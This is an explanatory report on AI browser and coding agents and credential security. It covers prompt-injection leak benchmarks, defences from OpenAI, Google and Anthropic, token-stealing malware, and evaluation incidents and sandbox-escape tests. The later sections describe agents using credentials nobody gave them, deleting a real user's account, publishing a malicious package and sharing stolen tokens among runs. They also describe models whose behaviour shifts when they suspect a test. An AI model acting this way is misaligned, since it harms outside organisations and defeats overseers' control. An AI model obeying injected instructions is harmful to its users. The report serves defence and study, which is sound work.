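Wang and colleagues measured part of the problem by having an agent handle private information on one simulated website and then visit another that contained an injected instruction to reveal it. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted. Their published results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas. For Comet, the totals are 92 in 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 in 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had to operate these browsers by hand, so they ran each combination of websites only three times. The totals are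 therefore more informative than the result for any one pair.

Refining the injection made it much more effective, which supports Zenity's claim. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked insurance details to a simulated Reddit page in 7% of runs when the researchers wrote the injection by hand. The rate rose to 53% when a program repeatedly rewrote the injection and kept the most successful versions.

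In runs without an injection, BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two sites in turn. But when one site was embedded in the other and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, it copied the private information from one site to the other every time. An agent can therefore break the separation between sites even without an attacker.

These rates can't be applied directly to the 1Password attack. In the benchmark, the private information was already in the context, because the user had asked the agent to work with it. For Zenity's invite to work, the agent also had to open 1Password, find a login and reveal the password, and each extra step could fail. Newer models may also resist these injections better.

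Zenity, LayerX and the University of Washington team used test accounts and planted data, and none reports a real victim. Real attacks could be hard to find, though, because the requests come from the user's own browser with a valid cookie and may look like the user's normal activity in a service's login records.

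## What browser makers do to limit a signed-in agent

A website that receives a valid cookie from the user's own browser has little reason to refuse the request, so most of the protection has to come from the company that makes the agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limit their browsing agents, but they differ on whose logins the agent can use.

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date when Atlas, the browser that Zenity and LayerX attacked, would stop working. For tasks that run in the background, OpenAI now offers a cloud browser, which runs on a separate computer and keeps its own cookies. Google's agent, auto browse, normally works in the user's own Chrome and can use any site where the user is signed in, according to the company's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome,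 an extension, also works in the user's browser.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins within reach | Only those made in the cloud browser | All those in the user's Chrome | All those in the same browser profile |
| Signing in | The user fills in a form hidden from the model | The user or Google Password Manager | The user or 1Password |
| Opening a new site | Asks by default | Software checks whether the site is relevant | Asks or checks automatically, depending on the mode |
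| Purchases | Asks first | Asks, or hands over to the user | Prohibited |
| Second model | Checks sign-in requests for phishing | Checks each proposed action | Checks each action, except in "Skip" mode |

### Browsing without the user's logins

The simplest protection is a browser without session cookies. If a hijacked agent opens the user's webmail there, it gets a login page. Atlas had a logged-out mode that worked this way, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief recommending it for any task that did not involve the user's accounts.

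The cloud browser originally accepted no credentials, and a task stopped if a site required a login. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI added a way to sign in, as Notebookcheck reports. The cloud browser still can't use the cookies or saved passwords in the user's own browser, but it keeps each new login for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. A regular user could therefore end up with a second browser signed in to most of their accounts.

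Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends that users create a similar separation themselves by setting up a browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts such as banking and healthcare. OpenAI also has an extension that lets its agent Codex work in the user's signed-in Chrome. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises using the desktop app's separate browser for public pages that need no login.

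Signing out protects accounts, but not private information that is already in the agent's context. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent tracks a package using details from a connected email account. A malicious tracking page could try to get the agent to enter other details from the same email. Signing out also prevents the agent from working inside an account, such as by comparing the plans offered to an existing customer.

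### Handing the login page to the user

When the cloud browser reaches a sign-in page, the agent pauses. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address. The user then types the username, password and any security code into a form that sends them directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the username and password are not visible to the model, and ChatGPT does not store them.

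Having the user take over to sign in keeps the password out of the agent's context, where a later injection could reach it. But the user has to be available, and the handover may fail. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and sometimes the controls froze or the login panel did not appear. Signing in worked better on an iPhone, although one site made the reviewer solve several CAPTCHAs first.

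Google uses a similar handover for Gemini Spark, an agent that can continue a task in a remote browser after the user closes their computer. If a website there requires a login, the task pauses until the user takes over.

### Letting a password manager fill in the login

A password manager can save the user from typing the password without giving it to the model. 1Password launched such a feature for Claude in July 2026. It works as follows:

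1. Claude reaches a login page and requests a login from 1Password.
2. 1Password shows the user which login Claude wants and why. The user approves it with a fingerprint or another biometric check, chooses a different login, or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the login through a channel that the agent cannot observe.
4. 1Password checks that the page does not expose the secrets. If the login attempt failed, it clears the fields.
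5. Claude resumes. It knows which login it used, but not the password or one-time code.

The pause in the third step is necessary because Claude takes screenshots of the page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude could read a password displayed as dots. If Claude kept reading while 1Password filled in the form, the password could still enter the context.

1Password also locks the rest of the vault when Claude takes control of the browser. This removes the weakness exploited in the Comet attack, in which the agent used an unlocked extension to open the whole account. The lock works only with compatible agents, and the user can switch it off, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). While the lock is on, the user can't use 1Password to sign in to other sites either. The Claude feature is in beta for paying users of Claude's desktop app on macOS, and Anthropic leaves it off by default for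 Team and Enterprise customers.

Google Password Manager can also sign Gemini in to a site without sharing the password with it. Google's permission applies to a particular site and lasts until the user removes it, while 1Password's access ends when the task does.

Neither password manager controls what the agent does with the session after the login. If Claude signs in to webmail and then reads a malicious email, the attacker can try to make it forward other messages, which doesn't require the password. Hiding the password still helps if the site requires it again before a sensitive change, such as setting a new password, because the user then gets an unexpected approval request.

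### Session cookies tied to a device

Attackers can also steal the session cookie. OpenAI told Atlas users who exported their cookies to treat the files as sensitive data, since an ordinary session cookie is a bearer token.

A session cookie is much less useful to a thief if it is bound to the user's device. Google has developed a way to do this in Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials. When the user signs in, the browser creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on the device, ideally in a security chip that never releases it, and gives the public key to the website. The website then issues a short-lived cookie, which typically lasts minutes. To renew it, the browser has to sign a random value from the website with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

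An attacker who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it. This gives the attacker minutes of access, rather than the weeks an ordinary cookie might allow.

Device binding would not stop a hijacked agent on the user's device from changing a password or sending a message. The agent does not need to copy anything because it works through the browser that holds the key, and that browser renews the cookie whether the user or an attacker prompted the request.

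The scheme requires almost no effort from the user because the browser does the signing. But each website has to support it, and the user can't move a session to another machine, so someone who wants to use the same account in a cloud browser has to sign in again there.

### Permission for each website

By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. They can also allow or block individual sites. The Codex extension has similar controls, but it asks every time before it accesses the user's browsing history, with no option to always allow access.

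Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manual", Claude asks before each action or, in the older side panel, proposes a plan that lists the sites it will use. In "Auto", the default in the newer side panel, it reviews each action for safety and asks only when needed. In "Skip", it acts without asking for approval and without automatic checks. Company administrators can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites.

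A permission request can alert the user to a hijack. A puzzle page that suddenly needs access to GitHub, as in BioShocking, should look suspicious. But the user gets no such warning if they have already chosen to always allow GitHub.

Permission for a whole site is also broad. A user who allows a webmail site lets the agent read emails from strangers and send replies, so an attack that stays inside the mailbox needs no further permission. Asking the user before every action is more precise, but it takes so much attention that doing the task by hand may be quicker.

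### Limits on where one task can read and write

Google tries to set these limits automatically. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read from origins on the first list, and can read, click and type on those on the second. When the agent requests a new origin, separate software checks whether it is relevant to the task. That software does not receive untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly.

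Suppose a user asks Gemini to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site could be read-only, while the shop has to be writable. The user's bank has nothing to do with the task, so it would be on neither list, and Chrome should refuse if the recipe page told the agent to open it. The browser can also remove unrelated embedded pages, such as advertisements, before the model receives the page.

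This is more practical than the rule Trail of Bits proposed, which would stop an agent from sending any more requests once it had read from two origins. But the limits still allow data to move from any readable origin to any writable one. If a task involves both the user's email and a public forum, a hijacked agent could copy an email into a forum post without leaving the permitted sites.

Google's first version tracked only the writable origins, so the agent could presumably click and type on any site it was allowed to read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still lists the restriction to relevant origins as a central protection, but does not mention a separate read-only list.

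Chrome also restricts model-generated web addresses to known, public ones. This blocks the channel through which Comet sent out the stolen password. All these limits may lead Chrome to refuse a site that the task needs. Google expects to keep adjusting the limits to reduce such interruptions.

### Confirmation before sensitive actions

All three companies try to stop the agent before it takes a serious action. The cloud browser asks the user before making payments, bookings and other actions that could be hard to reverse. Google also asks before the agent sends a message or submits a form, and may have users complete purchases themselves. Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases or permanently deleting files at all.

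These rules differ in how firmly the software enforces them. Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before opening one. Injected text can't change that comparison. For purchases and messages, a model has to recognise that the action is sensitive, so Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Google warns that Gemini could still complete a purchase without permission.

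Anthropic's list of prohibited actions also includes following instructions from emails or web content. A simple software rule can't enforce this, because the model first has to recognise that some text is an instruction and that the user didn't write it.

Confirmations also miss attacks that only involve reading. Opening an email is not a consequential action by most definitions, but its contents may be what the attacker wants. Confirmations take up the user's time as well, and a background task can't finish while the agent waits for a reply.

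### A second model that checks each action

Google and Anthropic also run a second check on the agent's proposed actions, but they give the checker different information. Google uses a separate Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered web page. It checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the main model has to plan again. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user.

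The critic should easily reject an attempt to open a password manager during a task about accepting a meeting. It is harder to catch an attack when the user asks for a reply to an email and hidden instructions change what the reply says. Sending a reply fits the task, so the critic would need enough information about the reply's content to detect the problem.

Anthropic's check on actions has access to the latest screenshot, which gives it more evidence about what the agent is doing but may also expose it to the attacker's text. Anthropic also screens incoming content for injections before it can affect Claude, and Google checks each page while its main model is running.

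The extra checking in Claude's Auto mode uses more of the user's allowance. It also reduces the user's privacy, because Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check.

### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic has published the most figures on how often prompt injection defeats a browsing agent.

| Model or product | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude extension, August 2025 | 123 test cases, with Claude acting without approval | 23.6%, or 11.2% with safeguards |
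| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional attackers, 129 web environments | About 31% before safeguards |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's combination of known effective techniques, number of attempts not stated | Under 0.08% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

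Willison (2025) called the 11.2% in the first test "a catastrophic failure rate". The later results are much better, but the rows do not form a single trend because the tests changed. The 31% that VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.8 is higher than the 8.0% that Anthropic measured for the older Opus 4.5, most likely because the newer test was harder. It used professional attackers and websites that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training.

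An adaptive attacker, who can change the attack after each failure, is a more realistic test than a fixed set of malicious pages. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

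The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, since these appear to be the same scenarios in which attacks often succeeded against Opus 4.8. However, if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

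Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Neither OpenAI's cloud browser page nor Parker's account of Chrome gives a success rate, although Google uses one internally to judge changes to its defences. Wang and colleagues tested Atlas, so their results are not a reliable guide to the cloud browser that replaced it.

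## Malware that steals tokens from developers' machines

Browser makers limit what an agent can do, but malware on the same computer can copy the files that store the agent's tokens without going through the agent or its model.

### Where an agent keeps its own login

A coding agent stores its login so that the user doesn't have to sign in for every session. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex can keep its tokens in a plaintext file called auth.json or in the system keychain, an encrypted store that the operating system manages. OpenAI tells users to treat the file like a password. According to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, Claude Code uses the keychain on macOS but a plaintext file on Linux and Windows. Claude Code stores another token when a user connects an MCP server through a browser login.

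On Linux, only the owner's account can read Claude Code's credentials file, but malware usually runs under that account. Netwrix, a security company, examined 14 AI tools and found that most of their credentials were stored in plain-text files in predictable places.

### The Nx attack of August 2025

Nx is a tool for building software projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of it on npm. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the Nx team's account of how they got the publishing token:

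1. The attackers opened a pull request with shell commands in its title. A workflow that checked titles ran the commands, the same kind of mistake as the one in Codex's handling of branch names.
2. The commands took the workflow's GitHub token, which could change the repository because Nx still had an old default setting.
3. With this token, the attackers created a branch containing their own script and started the publishing workflow on it.
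4. The script sent them Nx's npm token, and they used it to publish the altered packages themselves.

The packages were available for four hours. Each contained a script that ran on installation and copied the process environment, including any API keys, along with the user's GitHub and npm tokens. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it ran them with permission requests switched off and asked them to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. Finally, it used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository and upload the results there.

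The original analysis, by GitGuardian (2025), found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid, in 1,079 public repositories. People often count these repositories as machines, but one machine could produce several if the script ran more than once. Only the summary at the top of the analysis calls them "systems". The security company Wiz traced 250 file uploads to 225 users (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*).

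The figure of 1,079 is probably too low for the whole attack. Wiz puts the number of users with leaked secrets at more than 1,700. Others may have run the script without leaking anything, because the upload worked only if GitHub's command-line tool was on the machine.

The AI search found few of the leaked secrets. GitGuardian found that the script called an AI tool on 366 systems, but only 95 of them produced the requested list. Wiz reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, while Gemini refused less often but often couldn't search outside its working folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The attackers obtained roughly 20,000 files this way, containing fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

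GitGuardian calls the refusals a valuable security control, but they protected only the files that the AI tools would have found. The script had already taken most of the valuable data by reading the environment and the tokens directly.

### Two days of valid tokens

GitHub soon deleted the public repositories, but this did not revoke the tokens in them. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. On 28 August the attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

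Nearly 80% of the GitHub tokens still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and the share fell to about 5%. If GitHub had done this when it deleted the first repositories, it could have prevented most of the second wave. Revoking them did not affect the other credentials. When Wiz published its analysis, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid, and any of them might have allowed the same attack on another project.

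Nx has since stopped storing an npm token. It now uses trusted publishing, in which npm recognises the project's publishing workflow and issues a temporary credential for each release. This alone might not have been enough, because the attackers had been able to start the publishing workflow with their own script, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor.

### How Shai-Hulud spread

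Three weeks later, attackers automated the theft and use of publishing tokens with Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself to new victims). *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how it worked. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for GitHub tokens and cloud API keys, sent them to the attacker, and published them in a repository on the victim's account. It then logged in to npm as the victim, added itself to other packages, and released new versions of them.

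The worm infected more than 500 packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed them and blocked uploads containing the worm's code, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

To spread, the worm had to keep finding machines with a working publishing token, and long-lived tokens made this easy. Until October 2025, a developer could create an npm publishing token that never expired, use it for one release, and leave it in a settings file for years. These were also bearer tokens, which anyone who obtained them could use. Datadog Security Labs notes that most allowed publishing to npm in general, rather than publishing one package once. The worm could therefore use a single token to infect every package the token's owner maintained.

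GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced a default lifetime of seven days for new publishing tokens and a maximum of 90. If a developer creates a new token for each of four evenly spaced releases a year, a worm that arrives on a random day has about an 8% chance of finding a valid token with the seven-day lifetime and a nearly 100% chance with the 90-day lifetime. The maximum therefore gives this developer almost no protection. GitHub also revoked the older "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account.

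A short lifetime does not protect a token if malware is running while the token is in use. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. TanStack used trusted publishing and had no npm token to steal. Adlam's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* reports that the attackers took a temporary credential from the memory of the machine that ran TanStack's workflow. VentureBeat reports that the new worm reached 172 packages within 48 hours and that every malicious version carried a genuine certificate of origin.

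### Infostealers that collect agents' files

Nx and Shai-Hulud reached developers through trusted packages. Infostealers, malware that copies passwords, cookies and other valuable data, more often arrive with pirated software or fake installers. Their operators use the data or sell it.

In September 2026, two companies reported on infostealers and AI accounts. One of them, the antivirus maker Gen Digital, studied the lists of files that infostealers collect. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* reports that agents' files now appear on these lists beside browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) and Coker's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) describe two more examples, found by other researchers.

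| Infostealer | Agents and AI tools whose data it collects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | Rubín |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Rubín |
| CallbackBeaver | Claude, Cursor | Rubín |
| Djinn Stealer, on macOS | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Rubín |
| Kynx | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and five others | Expert Insights |
| Aoki | Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and others | Coker |

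Many infostealers download their lists of files to steal from the operator, who may only need to add the location of an agent's files to target it. Machines that are already infected then start sending those files too. Over three months, Gen Digital's software detected Amatera or Remus on the computers of tens of thousands of its users. A detection does not show that the malware stole anything, and Rubín does not say how many agent logins were stolen.

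Okta, which sells login services, analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. A seller had released the data free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. One victim had downloaded a computer game with Remus hidden inside it.

The data included 561 login tokens for Anthropic from 404 machines, and 32 for Cursor from 26 machines. On the day of the release, 164 of the Anthropic tokens and 16 of the Cursor tokens had not expired. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most issued by OpenAI. Okta concluded that AI-related tokens were stolen from most of the machines, but this depends on counting Google logins, which cover all of Google's services. Anthropic tokens were stolen from only about 7% of the machines.

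Most of these tokens came from browsers, not coding agents' files, so Okta's figures do not measure how often the thefts Rubín describes succeed. Some unexpired tokens may also have stopped working because the service revoked them. On the other hand, sellers give away some data to attract subscribers, and paying customers presumably get fresher tokens.

### What a stolen agent login unlocks

Paid usage is the easiest thing for a thief to take. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic told some customers that someone was using stolen Claude sessions to consume their allowance. A thief can also spend the user's prepaid credits. If automatic top-ups are on, the account keeps buying more, up to the user's spending limit.

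A stolen API key can cost a company far more. *[FORECAST] Stolen AI Tokens Are Becoming the New Cloud Skeleton Key* (Wes, 2026) describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the attackers used about $600,000 worth of model credits in three weeks. In another case, an unnamed organisation's charges came to nearly $1 million after thieves connected its credentials to a service that resells access to models. Neither case is known to have started with an infostealer, and METR's attackers got the key from an agent through an exposed dashboard. But thieves can run up the same charges with a key that malware copies from a file.

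Past conversations may be worth more to a thief than use of the account. Rubín points out that developers show agents private code, error logs and unfinished inventions, and sometimes paste in passwords. A thief may find these in saved transcripts or in the account. The history also helps the thief work out which projects matter and who works on them.

The theft can extend beyond the AI account, because the MCP settings on the machine may contain keys for databases, cloud services and code repositories. According to Coker, the security company Symantec warned that tokens stolen by Aoki can expose the repositories, cloud services and automated build systems linked to a developer's account. Some connections use short-lived tokens or require the user to approve a new login, so a copied settings file does not give access to them.

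### Which defences apply

Better resistance to prompt injection does not stop infostealers, because they do not need a model to steal tokens. The Nx malware did prompt a model, but through a command run from the user's own account rather than through text hidden in a document. A second factor at login does not stop a thief who already has the session, but if npm requires one for every release, it can stop a worm from publishing.

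A system keychain protects tokens from malware that only copies known files, but is less effective against malware that can request them from the keychain. Rubín warns that encryption may fail if the application unlocks its data for any program the user runs. Attacks on Chrome support this warning. Google added stronger encryption for browser data in 2024, but Okta says infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

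Separate user accounts protect keys better, because the operating system normally stops a program in one account from reading another's private files. If a developer runs the agent and installs packages in an account that holds only test keys, a script like the one in Nx can't read the production keys in the main account. The script can still read the agent's own login, because the agent needs access to it. Ganesan therefore proposes keeping the keys in a separate program, outside the agent's account.

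Binding a token to a private key prevents a thief from using the stolen token only if malware can't also copy the key. In February 2026, an infostealer stole the files of an agent called OpenClaw, including its device key. TechNadu's *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations* explains that the thief could use this key to impersonate the victim's device.

Even if the key is in a security chip, malware on the machine can use the chip to sign a request. Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, would refuse requests from programs it had not started and require a person's approval for risky actions. Ganesan concedes that the first check is weaker on systems that can't reliably identify which program sent a request.

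Revoking a token quickly works however it was stolen, but the malware must also be removed. Anthropic signed affected users out, removed their saved cards and refunded the charges it had linked to the thefts. It also told them that these steps did not remove the malware, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. If a user signs in again on the infected computer, the malware can steal the new session. Rubín advises using a clean device to end AI sessions and replace the keys of every connected service.

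The May 2026 worm could erase the user's home folder if someone revoked the stolen tokens while the machine was still connected, so the owner had to isolate the machine before revoking them. Removing the infected package was not enough to clean the machine. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that the worm had also added itself to Claude Code's hooks, so it ran again the next time the developer used the agent.

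## Agents that used credentials nobody had given them

In the cases described so far, attackers used hijacked agents or malware to get a victim's data or tokens. An agent can also find a credential while working on its own task and use it because it helps. In 2026 this happened in security tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the credentials gave the agents access to other organisations' systems.

### Four tests that reached real systems

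Anthropic was running capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tests measure how well a model can hack, so Anthropic runs them without the safeguards of its public products. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Each prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. The prompts did not list the systems in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag.

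Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | Credentials it found or used | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | A password in a file on an outside machine, then others | Its computing budget ran out |
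| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag | A real company's application and infrastructure credentials | It lost access when the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software registry | A login that led to the internet, then a security company's credentials | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The test system switched off the target after 24 hours | An unrelated company's access tokens and passwords | It recognised a real company and stopped |

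The Opus 4.6 version tried to quit as soon as its target was unreachable, but a fault in the test software made the quit command fail. It tried seven more times, then found an outside machine it could enter and a file there that listed a password. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the password gave it administrator-level access, and it then collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

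Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on the practice target before it discovered a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model acknowledged at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 had read that employees of its fictional target would install a certain Python package, which did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to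 check new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to open that security company's live database.

The security company could have prevented this last step by keeping database credentials off the machine that installs unknown packages. Controlling outbound network traffic from the test environment would have prevented all four incidents.

Only the internal research model stopped by itself, and it may not do so reliably. When Anthropic restarted it many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed away within ten actions in 5.5% of trials.

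### The credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but some reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks.

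OpenAI's technical report describes how one credential led to another:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could write to the site, then posted the credentials on the package server, where agents in other test runs could read them.
2. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its process environment, which contained a credential for the company's production systems.
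3. Agents in other runs reused that credential and collected more, including credentials for cloud services, Hugging Face's private network, its code repositories and its messaging platform.
4. By 13 July the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

The agents had started using the package server as a message board, so when one found a token, the others soon had access to it. This made it harder to end the intrusion by stopping a single run.

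Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same intrusion.

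The 14 user credentials worked for anyone who found them. If their owners or Hugging Face had revoked them once they became public, the agents would have needed another way to write to the site. The production credential was in the environment of a server that processes strangers' files, much like the secrets on the GitHub runners. Less would have been exposed if that environment had contained no valuable credentials.

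On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own systems found a key that earlier agents, using a different model, had left in storage. The package server accepted any token signed with this key, so the agents could make themselves new administrator tokens. In such a case, revoking the old tokens does not help until someone replaces the key.

Similar behaviour had already appeared outside security tests. On 13 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not find. It had internet access and used another person's exposed Hugging Face token to search for the file.

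### Bait outside a weakened sandbox

Incidents cannot show how often a model would use a stray credential, because nobody knows how many times it had the chance. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish the task.

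杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system, has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. A prompt may stress urgency or include an instruction to search, but it never includes a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside it. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so the model cannot reach real systems.

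Anthropic's Siren test distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without good grounds. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but used something there without good grounds in only 0.6% to 1.6%, as *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. Mythos 5 used something there without good grounds in 25.8% of scenarios.

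Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, according to 杨, though its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped.

An agent that opens a file of passwords has them in its context even if it never uses them, so a low rate of use does not mean that the credentials stayed private.

The results also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic ran another test with coding tasks that a model could not finish inside its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Yet Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without good grounds in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios, according to 杨. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's safety report on the model, also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

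### What suspicion of a test does to the figures

A model that suspects a test may leave a planted credential alone and still take a similar one in real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measurement of this suspicion from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the results. The judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

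Those transcripts come from a general audit of behaviour, so the 43% does not apply directly to Siren. cheema mainly objects that the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the suspicion changes behaviour.

A model that concludes the systems around it are fake may treat breaking into them as harmless, whereas one that concludes someone is checking its conduct has a reason to be careful. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

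Siren's rates could therefore be lower or higher than the rates in real work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models did better after a separate incident because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

### A false belief about permission

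In July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The models believed this because the prompt had said they had no internet access. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

The evidence supports this best for Opus 4.7. Anthropic paused the model's transcript at various points and asked it questions. The model said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. The researchers then edited the transcript just before the attack and reran the model from there. Without edits, the model engaged the real system in about 69% of trials. Adding evidence that the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those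 trials the model only read from the system. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

However, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked exactly who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The explanation works less well for Mythos 5, which kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

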